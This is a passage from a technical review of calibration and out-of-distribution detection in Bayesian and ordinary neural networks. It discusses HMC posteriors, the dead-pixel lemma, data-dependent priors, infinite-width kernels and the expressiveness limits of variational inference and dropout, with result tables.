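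The calculation also shows that the approximate formula overstates the chance of the other class about sixfold at $r = 3$, where it gives a confidence of 0.992 and the exact limit for a Gaussian is 0.9987. This error comes from the last step, which changes $\Phi$ back to $\sigma$, a function with heavier tails. The error is slightly larger than the effect of replacing the Gaussian with the equal-variance Student-t. The bounds of Kristiadi and colleagues apply to the approximate confidence, and the exact confidence can exceed them.

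A deep ensemble's confidence has a similar limit. Far from the training data, each member is almost certain of one class, so the ensemble's confidence in a class approaches the share of members that choose it. If five members split three to two, the confidence approaches 0.6, and if all five agree, it approaches 1, however much their logits differ in size. Ulmer and Cinà (2020) proved in *Know Your Limits* that, under mild conditions, the usual measures of uncertainty approach a fixed level as one input feature grows. Their result also covers ensembles and variational inference, and they concluded that such methods cannot reliably detect OOD inputs. This is justified in the sense that the fixed level need not be higher than the uncertainty on familiar inputs, but it can be, as it was in most of the Laplace experiments.

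### Adding an extra class

A network with a single weight setting can also avoid the problem if it has an additional class for unfamiliar inputs. An ordinary extra class is not enough, because its logit is linear far out like all the others and may not have the largest slope. Rashid and colleagues instead use the logit

$$z_{\text{extra}}(x) = \sum_j w_j\,g_j(x)^2 + b, \qquad w_j > 0$$

where the $g_j(x)$ are the outputs of the last hidden layer. These outputs grow in proportion to $\delta$ along almost every ray, so the extra logit grows like $\delta^2$ and overtakes the rest. The probability of the extra class tends to 1, and that of every original class to 0. To make the extra class useful closer to the data as well, they train it on 300,000 miscellaneous images.

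The method accepted none of the far-away noise in any of the experiments, while an ordinary network accepted over 99 percent. An ordinary extra class was unreliable, since for a digit classifier it rejected all of one kind of far-away noise but accepted 99.9 percent of another. A density model, which fits Gaussians to the hidden-layer outputs of familiar images, also rejected all far-away noise. The results were quite different for more realistic OOD images, again measured as the percentage accepted as familiar.

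| Trained on | Ordinary | Density model | Ordinary extra class | Squared extra class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 10.9 | 47.7 | 3.3 | 6.6 |
| House numbers | 23.7 | 8.0 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Animals and vehicles | 51.1 | 38.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| 100 kinds of object | 77.2 | 66.0 | 27.5 | 25.9 |

On these images, the density model was much worse than the ordinary extra class, even though it was perfect on far-away noise. Both extra-class methods benefited from the 300,000 additional images, so comparing them with the first two columns is not entirely fair.

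The extra class helps with detection more than with calibration under covariate shift. It adds a term to the softmax denominator but leaves the ratios between the original classes' probabilities unchanged. So if a user knows that an input far from the training data belongs to one of the original classes, the network's probabilities given that knowledge are as extreme as without the extra class.

### Six algorithms on one problem

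Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025), in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, compared four neural methods and two other Bayesian ones on synthetic data with known class probabilities. The neural methods were an ensemble, an ensemble with a modified loss, dropout, and evidential deep learning, in which one network outputs a distribution over class probabilities. Each input was a point in the plane, and its class probabilities depended only on its distance from the origin. Nearly all the training points were within about 50 units of the origin, while the out-of-distribution (OOD) points were 700 to 1,000 units away.

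All six methods were fairly well calibrated on inputs similar to their training data. On the out-of-distribution points, the neural methods gave the second class a probability of about 1, with almost no uncertainty. The notable exceptions were evidential deep learning on one dataset, where noisy estimates averaged about 0.9, and one ensemble whose members diverged. A Gaussian process classifier gave about 0.5. A Dirichlet process mixture, which models the density of inputs in each class, started near 0.5 but moved towards 1 with more training data, perhaps because of numerical errors.

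In each class, the distance from the origin followed a gamma distribution, so we can calculate the true class probabilities and check whether the neural networks' certainty was right. In one dataset, the odds of the second class are $r_0^2/54$ at distance $r_0$, so its true probability at 700 units is 0.9999 and the networks were nearly correct. In the other dataset, the true probability of the second class peaks at 0.81 at a distance of 30, drops below one half at about 63, and is below $10^{-32}$ at 700, where the networks were almost certain of the wrong class. Even a training set of 10,000 points would be expected to contain fewer than one point beyond 63 units, so the networks could hardly learn about the reversal from the data.

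In both datasets, the second class is the more common one at the outer edge of the training data in every direction. Ensemble members that all continue this trend agree, so averaging them adds no uncertainty. Grefsrud and colleagues also tried many other network sizes and training settings, but the networks that gave less extreme probabilities far from the training data had learned the familiar data badly. The study did not include a Laplace approximation or HMC, so it does not test the claims of Kristiadi and colleagues directly.

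### What limits at infinity mean for images

Image pixels lie between 0 and 1, so no valid image is arbitrarily far from the training data, and the theorem of Hein and colleagues does not apply directly. To test whether classifiers are also overconfident on valid noise images, they took the noise images they had scaled up until the classifier reached 99.9 percent confidence and clipped the pixels back into the valid range. Between 98.7 and 99.9 percent of the clipped images still got a confidence above 95 percent.

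It is less clear how often such images would occur in practice. The digit classifier averaged only 46 percent confidence on unscaled smoothed noise. The classifier of animals and vehicles averaged 80 percent on house numbers, which is too high for images that belong to none of its classes but well below the limit. The theorem does not explain the 80 percent average, because it does not give a distance at which confidence becomes high.

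The limit of 1 can be irrelevant in practice. Hein and colleagues trained networks to have low confidence on noise, including noise that an optimiser had altered to raise their confidence. For the digit classifier, the median factor by which an input had to be scaled to reach 99.9 percent confidence rose from 1.5 to $3 \times 10^{15}$. The theorem still holds for that network, but no real input is that large. The same training lowered the animal and vehicle classifier's average confidence on house numbers from 80 to 26 percent, but its confidence stayed at 76 percent on photographs of other objects, which look more like its training data.

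The theorem matters more for inputs without a natural upper limit, such as time. Hoffmann and Klein trained a network to predict the stage of Alzheimer's disease from a scan and a date, using 942 observations of 242 people from 2005 to 2008. They tested it on observations from 2016 to 2025. They report that the network can become nearly certain just a few years past the training data, and that a Laplace approximation over the last layer substantially improved the long-term predictions. However, the later test sets contain only 103 observations, and the researchers used some out-of-sample data to choose the prior variance.

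## Does an accurately computed posterior stay reliable when the inputs change?

The best available posterior samples give better predictions than ordinary training on photographs like those in the training data, but not on blurred, noisy or pixelated ones. The Bayesian methods in the previous section were mostly approximations that needed little computation, so their failures could have come from the approximation instead of the posterior. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) removes most of this ambiguity but requires a great deal of computation.

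### The HMC study

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, ran HMC on 512 TPUs, Google's machine-learning chips. The network was a ResNet-20, a 20-layer image classifier, and the training data were 40,960 photographs of animals and vehicles from CIFAR-10. Each weight had an independent Gaussian prior with variance 1/5. One sample took about an hour and 70,000 gradient calculations over the whole training set. The researchers kept 240 samples from each of three independent chains. Together, the chains took as much computation as 60 million ordinary training passes through the data.

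Nobody can prove that such a sampler has covered the whole posterior. The chains gave nearly the same distribution for about 91 percent of the predicted probabilities on test images, but some weights clearly differed between chains. The samples are therefore better evidence about the posterior's predictions than about its weights.

The table gives the percentage of images each method classified correctly, averaged over three runs. The corrupted images come from CIFAR-10-C, a set of the test photographs distorted in various ways at five intensities. Langevin sampling needs less computation and works by adding random noise to ordinary training steps.

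| Method | Ordinary images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6 | 70.9 |
| Single trained network | 83.4 | 71.0 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.5 | 77.0 |
| Variational inference | 86.5 | 75.4 |
| Langevin sampling | 89.3 | 78.8 |

On ordinary images, HMC also had the best log loss. The single network had the worst ECE, while HMC and the other methods had similar ECE. On corrupted images, HMC had the lowest average accuracy, but it trailed the single network by far less than the variation between runs. At high corruption intensities, the single network did better than HMC on both accuracy and log loss. The results for ECE were mixed.

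Izmailov and colleagues concluded that good performance by a Bayesian method on corrupted images may be a sign that it approximates the posterior poorly. Compared with ordinary Langevin sampling, two more elaborate versions made predictions closer to HMC's and were less accurate on corrupted images, which supports this view. Variational inference fits the pattern less well, because its predictions were further from HMC's than those of ordinary Langevin sampling, but it was also less accurate.

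The study also tested out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, using the confidence of the averaged prediction as the score. The table gives the probability that a random unfamiliar image gets a lower confidence than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is chance.

| Unfamiliar images | HMC | Deep ensemble | ODIN | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object) | 0.857 | 0.853 | 0.858 | 0.882 |
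| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.881 | 0.853 | 0.967 | 0.991 |

ODIN and the Mahalanobis method are specialised detectors of unfamiliar inputs. ODIN adjusts the temperature and slightly alters the input, while the Mahalanobis method measures how far an image's hidden-layer values lie from those of the training classes. HMC was about as good as ODIN on CIFAR-100, whose photographs resemble the training data, but much worse than both detectors on house numbers, which ought to be easier to recognise as unfamiliar.

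A Bayesian neural network with an exact posterior stays calibrated on average under covariate shift if its prior and likelihood are right. Since HMC computes the posterior fairly accurately, its poor log loss on corrupted photographs suggests that the prior or likelihood is wrong. In a small regression experiment, Izmailov and colleagues made both correct by generating the data from a network whose weights they drew from the prior. HMC's predictions then became less certain away from the data, and the true function stayed within three standard deviations of the predicted mean.

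### Dead pixels

The HMC network from that study correctly classified 44 percent of the most heavily pixelated photographs, compared with 69 percent for a MAP estimate. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) traced such failures to weights that the training data do not constrain.

Their simplest example is a dead pixel, one that is black in every training image. In the standard set of handwritten digits, MNIST, the corner pixels are dead. A first-layer weight $w_0$ attached to such a pixel is always multiplied by zero, so the likelihood of the training data depends only on the remaining weights $w_{\text{rest}}$. If the prior treats $w_0$ as independent of the others, the posterior is

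$$p(w_0, w_{\text{rest}} \mid D) \;\propto\; \underbrace{p(D \mid w_{\text{rest}})\,p(w_{\text{rest}})}_{\text{does not contain } w_0}\; p(w_0)$$

The posterior for $w_0$ is therefore exactly its prior, however many images the network has seen. This is the dead-pixel lemma, which extends the earlier example of a two-weight linear model to networks. The MAP estimate puts $w_0$ at the peak of the prior, which is normally zero, so the MAP network ignores the pixel. In the Bayesian average, each sampled network multiplies the pixel by a different random number. This has no effect until a test image has a corner pixel that isn't black.

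The same problem arises without a dead pixel if two neighbouring pixels are equal in every training image. The data then constrain the sum of their two weights but not the difference, which affects the prediction for any test image in which the pixels differ. Izmailov and colleagues proved that, with independent Gaussian priors of equal variance, the posterior matches the prior along every direction in which the training inputs do not vary. The proof rotates the inputs so that the constant direction becomes a dead pixel, which works because rotation leaves such a prior unchanged. For convolutional networks, which use the same small filter across an image, the result applies to directions in which small patches of the training images do not vary.

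The rotation argument does not work for a Laplace prior. If the data fix the sum of the two weights at some positive number $s$, the joint Laplace density is the same for every split of $s$ into two positive parts and falls off exponentially as either weight goes below zero. The spread of the difference between the weights therefore depends on $s$, whereas with a Gaussian prior it is the same for every $s$.

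The researchers tested the explanation by adding noise to digits along selected directions. Noise along the 50 directions in which the training images varied least greatly worsened the HMC network's performance but hardly affected the MAP network's. The two networks were similarly robust to noise along the 50 directions of greatest variation. The explanation also fits HMC's results on different kinds of corruption. HMC did badly on random noise, which breaks the regularities among pixels, but was competitive when digits were moved, which leaves their small patches mostly unchanged.

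Some approximate methods avoid the problem because they don't reproduce the posterior along the unconstrained directions. A deep ensemble averages several networks, each close to a MAP estimate. Variational inference with a separate Gaussian for each weight can reproduce the prior for a dead pixel, but not for most combinations of weights. The table gives the percent accuracy of a fully connected network on digits.

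| Images | MAP | Variational inference | HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.5 | 97.9 | 98.2 |
| Gaussian noise | 70.6 | 62.5 | 43.2 |
| Motion blur | 86.7 | 82.2 | 82.1 |
| Brightness | 50.6 | 68.9 | 22.3 |
| Stripe | 34.1 | 47.7 | 34.8 |

More samples helped HMC on some corruptions but not on others. Going from 10 to 1,200 samples raised its accuracy on striped digits from 28 to 38 percent, but its accuracy on brightened digits barely changed, from 24 to 23 percent.

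### One input feature under two priors

Suppose a hidden unit outputs $\max(0,\, 1 + wx)$, where the 1 comes from other features. Because the feature $x$ was always zero in training, the posterior for $w$ is the same as its prior, and $wx$ has the shape of that prior, stretched by $|x|$. The table gives the probability that $|wx| > 1$, which is enough to switch the unit off or double its output. The last column uses the wider Laplace prior from the digit experiments.

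| Feature value x | Gaussian, standard deviation 0.1 | Laplace, standard deviation 0.1 | Laplace, standard deviation 0.58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 × 10⁻²³ | 7 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.09 |
| 2.5 | 0.00006 | 0.0035 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0.046 | 0.059 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.78 |

When the shift is small, the Laplace prior makes large disturbances far more probable than a Gaussian prior with the same variance does. When the shift is large, a disturbance of 1 is no longer in the tail, and the Gaussian makes it slightly more probable. In most of the table, the prior's standard deviation matters more than its shape.

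In a regression model whose output is $1 + wx$ plus Gaussian noise, the prior on $w$ directly affects the tails of the predictive distribution, as in the earlier example with two weights. A Laplace prior gives the predictive distribution exponential tails wherever $x$ is not zero, and these tails become more prominent as $|x|$ grows.

The random weight also raises the average output of the hidden unit, because the unit cuts off negative values and keeps positive ones. When $wx$ has a standard deviation of 3, the average output is 1.76 under the Gaussian prior and 1.66 under the Laplace, while the MAP network still outputs 1. In a model that is linear in its weights, positive and negative values of $w$ would cancel, so the input shift would widen the prediction without moving its mean. Izmailov and colleagues therefore say the loss of accuracy occurs in networks that are nonlinear in their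 weights.

Real corruptions usually change many pixels at once, which weakens the effect of heavy tails. If $k$ dead pixels all take the same value, their total contribution under independent Laplace priors has a kurtosis of $3 + 3/k$. This is 6 for one pixel and 3.03 for 100 pixels, compared with 3 for a Gaussian.

### The Laplace prior on bright and foggy digits

When Izmailov and colleagues trained convolutional networks on digits and tested them on brightened or foggy ones, HMC with a Laplace prior did no better than random guessing, while deep ensembles stayed above 90 percent accuracy. This doesn't establish that the prior's heavy tails were the cause, because the Laplace prior also had a much larger variance than the Gaussian prior (1/3 versus 1/100), each chosen by a separate search.

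The difference in scale could explain the failure on its own. Brightening raises the average pixel by 1.44 training standard deviations. Shifting all of a filter's inputs by a constant $c$ shifts its output by $c$ times the sum of its weights. Each filter had 25 weights, so before accounting for the training data, the output shift has a standard deviation of about 0.7 under the Gaussian prior and 4.2 under the Laplace prior. A large negative shift turns off the units fed by that filter across the whole image, and the features it has learned are lost. The sum of 25 independent Laplace weights has a kurtosis of only 3.12, so its tails are almost Gaussian. This calculation is only a rough guide because the training data partly constrain these sums.

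Further tests tried each type of prior at several scales. Gaussian priors did worse than the MAP estimate on every corruption of the digits at every scale. Student-t priors matched or beat the MAP estimate on shifted, rotated and otherwise geometrically transformed digits, but like all the priors, they did badly on noise, brightness and fog. A heavy-tailed prior over weights therefore did not solve the problem, but these experiments do not show that heavy tails caused it either. In a separate comparison on ordinary film reviews, the HMC study found only small differences between prior families.

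### Accuracy is not calibration

Most results on corrupted images are accuracies, but a network can lose accuracy and stay calibrated if its confidence falls too. Izmailov and colleagues also measured log loss and ECE for a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. With standard priors, HMC was on average better than the MAP estimate on both measures, even though it was less accurate on most corruptions. HMC was worse on both measures for heavily pixelated photographs and for impulse noise, which replaces random pixels with extreme values. Deep ensembles were much better than HMC under heavy corruption. For the larger ResNet-20, HMC's average log loss at the highest corruption intensity was slightly worse than the MAP estimate's.

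Weight uncertainty made the predictions more cautious, which often compensated for the lost accuracy. But people can still recognise most of these photographs. A classifier that ranks "cat" first but with low confidence for a slightly noisy photograph of a cat may be calibrated, but it is less sharp than an ensemble that still recognises the cat.

### Priors that use the training inputs

If unconstrained weights keep their prior, a remedy is to give them a prior with very little spread. For the first layer, Izmailov and colleagues proposed the EmpCov prior

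$$w \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\; \alpha\Sigma + \epsilon I)$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, $\alpha$ sets the overall scale and $\epsilon$ is a small positive number. Along a direction in which the inputs have variance $s^2$, the prior variance is $\alpha s^2 + \epsilon$. If the inputs never vary in that direction, only $\epsilon$ is left. The prior depends on the training inputs but not on their labels.

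For the convolutional network on digits, EmpCov raised accuracy from 33 to 58 percent under Gaussian noise and from 91 to 96.5 percent under impulse noise. On corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs, HMC with EmpCov was the only version of HMC whose log loss and ECE were consistently about as good as a deep ensemble's. EmpCov did not help much with brightness or fog, which shift the inputs in a direction that also varies in the training data. To handle these corruptions, the researchers added a Laplace prior on the sum of each filter's weights. This prior is meant to keep the sum near zero, so its sharp peak matters more than its tails. With this addition, HMC matched or beat the MAP estimate on all but two of the digit corruptions.

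EmpCov relies on the assumption that directions with little variation in training are unimportant, but directions that vary a lot can also be unimportant. In one experiment, ten added pixels identified the correct digit in the training data but not in the test data. These pixels varied a lot in training, so the prior allowed large weights on them. A fully connected network with EmpCov had a log loss of 1.15, compared with 0.60 for an ordinary Gaussian prior and 0.53 for the MAP estimate.

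### Uncertainty follows the kernel

The dead-pixel lemma describes weights whose uncertainty remains after training and harms predictions. Remaining uncertainty is useful for detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, but exact inference does not guarantee that there will be any on those inputs. *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (D'Angelo and Henning, 2021) illustrates this with a model that allows only two functions, which differ at every input. Once the data rule out one of them, no epistemic uncertainty remains anywhere, including far from the data.

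In an infinitely wide network with independent Gaussian weights, the uncertainty depends on the kernel, the covariance between the outputs at two inputs. After one noiseless observation at $x_1$, the variance at a new input is

$$\mathrm{Var}\big(f(x) \mid f(x_1)\big) = k(x,x) - \frac{k(x,x_1)^2}{k(x_1,x_1)}$$

D'Angelo and Henning contrast the kernels of common architectures with the RBF kernel, $\exp(-\lVert x - x'\rVert^2/2\ell^2)$, where $\ell$ sets the length scale. Its prior variance is the same everywhere, and the reduction from a training point fades with distance. The remaining uncertainty behaves roughly like a constant minus an estimate of the density of the training inputs, which is what a detector needs. The kernel of a ReLU network has neither property. With one hidden layer and no biases, it is, up to a constant,

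$$k(x,x') = \lVert x\rVert\,\lVert x'\rVert\;\frac{\sin\theta + (\pi-\theta)\cos\theta}{\pi}$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the inputs. For example, suppose the only training input is (1, 0), and $\ell$ is 1.

| New input | Standard deviation, RBF kernel | Standard deviation, ReLU kernel |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (10, 0) | 1.00 | 0 |
| (0, 0.1) | 0.80 | 0.09 |
| (0, 1) | 0.93 | 0.95 |

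The posterior has no uncertainty about the ReLU network's output at (10, 0), nine units from the only observation. The network has no biases, so multiplying its input by ten multiplies its output by ten, and the observation determines the function along the whole ray from the origin through that point. Biases would add some uncertainty. The posterior is exact, so the certainty comes from the prior over functions.

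On a two-dimensional problem, D'Angelo and Henning found that the uncertainty of finite networks sampled with HMC already resembled the infinite-width pattern at moderate widths. They also computed exact posteriors for infinitely wide ReLU networks that each distinguished two handwritten digits. One ordinary test digit had much higher uncertainty than one picture of clothing. Networks with cosine activations gave an RBF-like pattern in low dimensions, but the link between uncertainty and input density probably becomes much weaker for images.

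High uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs is not always right, however. In another of their examples, the true function is periodic. A prior restricted to periodic functions had a test error of 0.014, compared with 0.029 for an RBF prior, and remained confident outside the range of the training data. This confidence is justified if the function is also periodic there, but it makes the uncertainty useless for detecting OOD inputs. Prior knowledge that improves extrapolation can therefore worsen OOD detection without harming calibration.

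### Calibration at infinite width

Infinite-width networks can nonetheless be much better calibrated than trained ones. *Exploring the Uncertainty Properties of Neural Networks' Implicit Priors* (Adlam, Lee and colleagues, 2020) used the Gaussian process limit as a prior over logits, passed the logits through softmax, and sampled from the resulting posterior. It compared this with an ordinary finite network of the same architecture, using CIFAR-10 as the training data for both. The table gives the results for convolutional networks.

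| Test | Measure | Trained network | Infinite-width posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | Accuracy | 57.6% | 60.9% |
| Ordinary images | ECE | 28.3% | 3.1% |
| Heaviest fog | Accuracy | 28.7% | 28.9% |
| Heaviest fog | ECE | 42.0% | 13.4% |
| House numbers | Average confidence | 71.8% | 46.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Average confidence | 81.2% | 47.4% |

In heavy fog the two networks were equally accurate, so the lower ECE came from more realistic confidence. The fully connected versions showed the same pattern, with an ECE of 5.7 percent in heavy fog compared with 27.9 percent after ordinary training. Adlam and colleagues concluded that the poor calibration of finite networks comes partly from ordinary training, not only from the prior over functions.

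The comparison is limited because fog was the only corruption tested and because the trained networks were unusually overconfident even on images like their training data. An accuracy near 60 percent is also low for these images. The infinite-width posterior still had an average confidence of 46 percent on images of house numbers, none of which belonged to its ten classes.

A more practical version applies an infinitely wide network to features from a large pretrained network. It treats classification as regression, which makes inference exact but requires a heuristic to convert the output into class probabilities. Across all the corruptions of CIFAR-10, its median accuracy was 81 percent and its median ECE was 2.5 percent. An ensemble of ordinary final layers on the same features had a median ECE of 15.4 percent. Adding dropout and temperature scaling to the ensemble lowered its median ECE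 to 2.8 percent, which removed most of the infinitely wide network's advantage.

### Small training sets

With very little data, many directions in the input space happen to be constant, so by the dead-pixel lemma, Bayesian averaging should do badly even without a shift. Izmailov and colleagues found this with 50 digits, where HMC was 53 percent accurate and the MAP estimate 66 percent. With 1,000 digits, the two were equally accurate.

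Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, obtained much better results with an approximate posterior. Their prior over weights was a tuned mixture of two Gaussians of different widths. With 500 training digits, the Bayesian network was 93 percent accurate and an ordinary network 84 percent. To detect out-of-distribution images, they used the entropy of the predicted class probabilities. The table gives the probability that an unfamiliar image has higher entropy than a digit.

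| Unfamiliar images | Ordinary, 500 digits | Bayesian, 500 digits | Ordinary, 5,000 digits | Bayesian, 5,000 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Characters from 50 alphabets | 0.15 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.999 |
| Japanese characters | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Letters A to J in various fonts | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.93 |

The value of 0.15 means the ordinary network was usually more certain about foreign characters than about digits. Part of the Bayesian advantage probably comes from regularisation, since the ordinary network had no prior and was less accurate. With a different score, based on distances between logits, the ordinary network trained on 500 digits rose to 0.99 on the foreign characters and 0.90 on the letters, both slightly better than the Bayesian network's results with entropy.

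The advantage almost disappeared when Raina and Schmah started from pretrained weights. With 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs and a prior centred on those weights, the Bayesian entropy score was better by at most 1.1 percentage points on four sets of unfamiliar images. The epistemic part of the entropy did worse than the full entropy, scoring 0.56 compared with 0.97 on pictures of textures. A likely reason is that the prior was so narrow that the sampled networks hardly disagreed.

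### Training for calibration and detection

Another approach is to train for calibration directly. *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (Huang, 2026) adds two terms to the variational inference objective. One penalises gaps between confidence and accuracy on familiar data, and the other lowers confidence on a set of unlabelled OOD examples. The second term can work against the first, because it may also lower confidence on familiar inputs. Kristiadi and colleagues' Laplace approximation had a similar side effect. Huang addresses this with a selector that withholds the network's answer when it predicts a mismatch between confidence and accuracy.

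The added terms reward behaviour that neither the prior nor the likelihood describes, so the resulting distribution over weights no longer approximates the original posterior. The model's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs depends partly on whether they resemble the OOD examples used in training. Huang therefore describes Bayesian learning as offering only "empirical reliability", in contrast to the guarantees of conformal prediction.

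### Varying only the unconstrained weights

The posterior in Miani's PhD thesis, *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026), varies only the directions that the training data leave unconstrained. A weight attached to a dead pixel is one of these directions, so it varies freely, as it does under HMC. The posterior therefore seems at first to have the dead-pixel problem too.

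Kristiadi and colleagues' analysis treats the network as linear in its weights near the trained setting. The trained weight for a dead pixel is zero, so under this approximation the logit for a two-class problem is $m + wx$, where $m$ is the ordinary network's logit, $x$ is the pixel's value, and $w$ has mean zero and variance 1. Lighting the pixel adds variance $x^2$ to the logit but leaves its mean at $m$, so the predicted class never changes. With $m = 4$, the approximate formula for averaging over uncertain weights gives a confidence of 0.98 at $x = 0$, 0.81 at $x = 4$ and 0.65 at $x = 10$. With HMC, the random weights pass through the full nonlinear network, where they can move the mean and change the class.

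Leaving the other weights fixed may also help, because a distribution that varies only the unconstrained directions keeps every sampled network's training predictions intact as long as the linear approximation holds. In the HMC study, Izmailov and colleagues found that individual HMC samples classified heavily noisy digits correctly about 20 percent of the time, compared with nearly 60 percent for an ordinarily trained network. Averaging makes up for weak individual samples on clean digits, but it could not on noisy ones. When the researchers artificially concentrated the posterior around its best settings, HMC became about as robust as ordinary training.

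Such a posterior can therefore respond to a lit corner pixel and still identify the digit. Whether its lower confidence is calibrated depends on why the pixel is lit. If the cause is dust on the scanner, the ordinary network is still right 98 percent of the time, so a confidence of 0.65 is far too low. If lit corners come with a different kind of image, the lower confidence may be justified. The training data contain no evidence about which case holds, because the corner was black in every training image.

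## When is a Gaussian prediction of a continuous quantity overconfident?

A Gaussian prediction can be overconfident because the noise has heavy tails, because the model treats an estimated variance as if it were known, or because an approximate posterior is too narrow. Replacing the Gaussian with a suitable Student-t can correct the first two problems. It does little about the third, because a posterior that is too narrow makes the whole prediction too narrow, not only its tails.

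The table gives the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated intervals in one example of each cause. In the first, the outcomes come from a Student-t with 5 degrees of freedom, and both predictions have the right mean and variance. The second is the earlier example of five observations from a Gaussian. In the third, the outcomes are Gaussian, but both predictions have a standard deviation that is a tenth of the true one, and the Student-t prediction has 5 degrees of freedom.

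| Cause | Gaussian, 95 percent interval | Student-t, 95 percent interval | Gaussian, 99.9 percent interval | Student-t, 99.9 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy-tailed noise | 94.8% | 95% | 99.2% | 99.9% |
| Variance estimated from five observations | 85% | 95% | 96% | 99.9% |
| Standard deviation ten times too small | 16% | 16% | 26% | 41% |

In the third case, the Student-t can greatly reduce log loss while doing little to correct the overconfidence. If the predicted standard deviation is 1 and the true one is 10, the average log loss is 50.9 for the Gaussian, 8.6 for the Student-t and 3.7 for the correct prediction, but the Student-t's 95 percent interval still misses 84 percent of outcomes.

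### Too little uncertainty between clusters of data

Standard approximations can produce errors this large. *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Foong, Burt and colleagues, 2019) studies regression data in separate clusters, where a network should be less certain between the clusters than at them. It proves that neither dropout nor variational inference with an independent Gaussian for each weight can represent this in networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units.

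The proof for dropout is short. If the first layer is fixed and the output weights $w_i$ and bias $b$ are independent, the variance of the network's output is

$$\mathrm{Var}\big(f(x)\big) = \sum_i \mathrm{Var}(w_i)\,\max\big(0, a_i(x)\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(b)$$

where $a_i(x)$, the input to hidden unit $i$, is linear in $x$ plus a constant. Each squared term is a convex function of $x$, so the sum is convex too. On a line between two points, the variance therefore never exceeds the larger of its values at the ends.

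For independent Gaussians, the first layer is also random and the bound is slightly weaker. For two points on opposite sides of the origin on a line through it, the variance at any point nearer the origin than both is at most the sum of the variances at the two points. If the standard deviation is 0.1 at each cluster, it can be at most 0.1 in the gap with dropout and 0.14 with independent Gaussians. These limits hold for every distribution in the two families, so a better prior or optimiser cannot remove them.

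A small example shows what independence leaves out. Take a network with one input and two fixed hidden units:

$$f(x) = w_1\max(0, x+1) + w_2\max(0, x)$$

Both weights have standard Gaussian priors, and there is one observation at $x = 1$ with a noise standard deviation of 0.1. Since $f(1) = 2w_1 + w_2$, the observation nearly fixes this sum but leaves each weight uncertain. In the exact posterior, a high $w_1$ goes with a low $w_2$. At $x = 0$ the output is $w_1$, so it remains uncertain. Independent Gaussians cannot represent the correlation, so they can only keep the sum nearly fixed by making both weights nearly certain.

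| Input | Standard deviation of f, exact posterior | Standard deviation of f, independent Gaussians |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.14 |

With the noise included, the approximate 95 percent interval at $x = 0$ would contain only 37 percent of outcomes, even if the prior and the noise level are right. The 95 percent interval of a Student-t with 5 degrees of freedom and the same variance would also contain 37 percent.

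The exact variance in Bayesian linear regression is convex, so a convex variance does not by itself show that an approximation is bad. Foong and colleagues therefore compared variational inference and dropout with HMC and the infinite-width Gaussian process on data in two clusters. HMC and the Gaussian process agreed almost perfectly, and both gave much higher uncertainty between the clusters than at them. Variational inference and dropout were as confident between the clusters as at them.

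Deeper networks can avoid the problem in theory. Foong and colleagues proved that with two hidden layers, both families contain distributions that match any continuous mean and variance function arbitrarily closely. But in their experiments, training did not produce such distributions. The standard deviation between the clusters was often about a tenth of the Gaussian process's, and adding layers did not help. When they started variational inference from a distribution with the right uncertainty between the clusters, optimisation removed that uncertainty, so the training objective was at least part of the cause.

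*Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) reports a more encouraging result for deeper networks. A three-layer network trained by variational inference was clearly less certain between clusters, though the effect was weaker than with HMC. Unlike the experiments by Foong and colleagues, this one used a range of temperatures to rebalance the prior against the data. The result therefore shows that deep networks with independent Gaussians can produce this uncertainty, but not that training with the standard objective reliably produces it.

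Foong and colleagues also tested the consequences on a dataset from a ship's propulsion system, with 14 features and 11,934 rows. Each method started with five labelled points and added 50 more, one at a time, always choosing the point with the most uncertain prediction. The table gives the root mean squared error afterwards. Always predicting the average would give an error of about 1.

| Method | One hidden layer, least certain points | One hidden layer, random points | Four hidden layers, least certain points | Four hidden layers, random points |
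|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite-width Gaussian process | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Variational inference | 0.94 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Dropout | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.47 |

With one hidden layer, choosing the least certain points instead of random ones cut the Gaussian process's error to a third, but made the errors of variational inference and dropout much larger. Variational inference selected no points from many clusters, including those nearest the centre of the data. Heavier tails with the same number of degrees of freedom for every prediction would not have changed its choices, because they leave the order of the variances unchanged.

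### Networks that output a variance

The second cause, treating an estimated variance as known, is common in networks that output both a mean $\mu(x)$ and a variance $\sigma^2(x)$ for each input. Their usual training objective is the Gaussian log loss, which for training point $i$ is, up to a constant,

$$\frac12\log\sigma^2(x_i) + \frac{\big(y_i - \mu(x_i)\big)^2}{2\sigma^2(x_i)}$$

Detlefsen, Jørgensen and Hauberg (2019), in *Reliable training and estimation of variance networks*, trained a network to predict the mean and variance of noisy data with inputs between 0 and 10. The predicted mean was almost perfect, but the predicted variance was much too small within this range and did not rise outside it.

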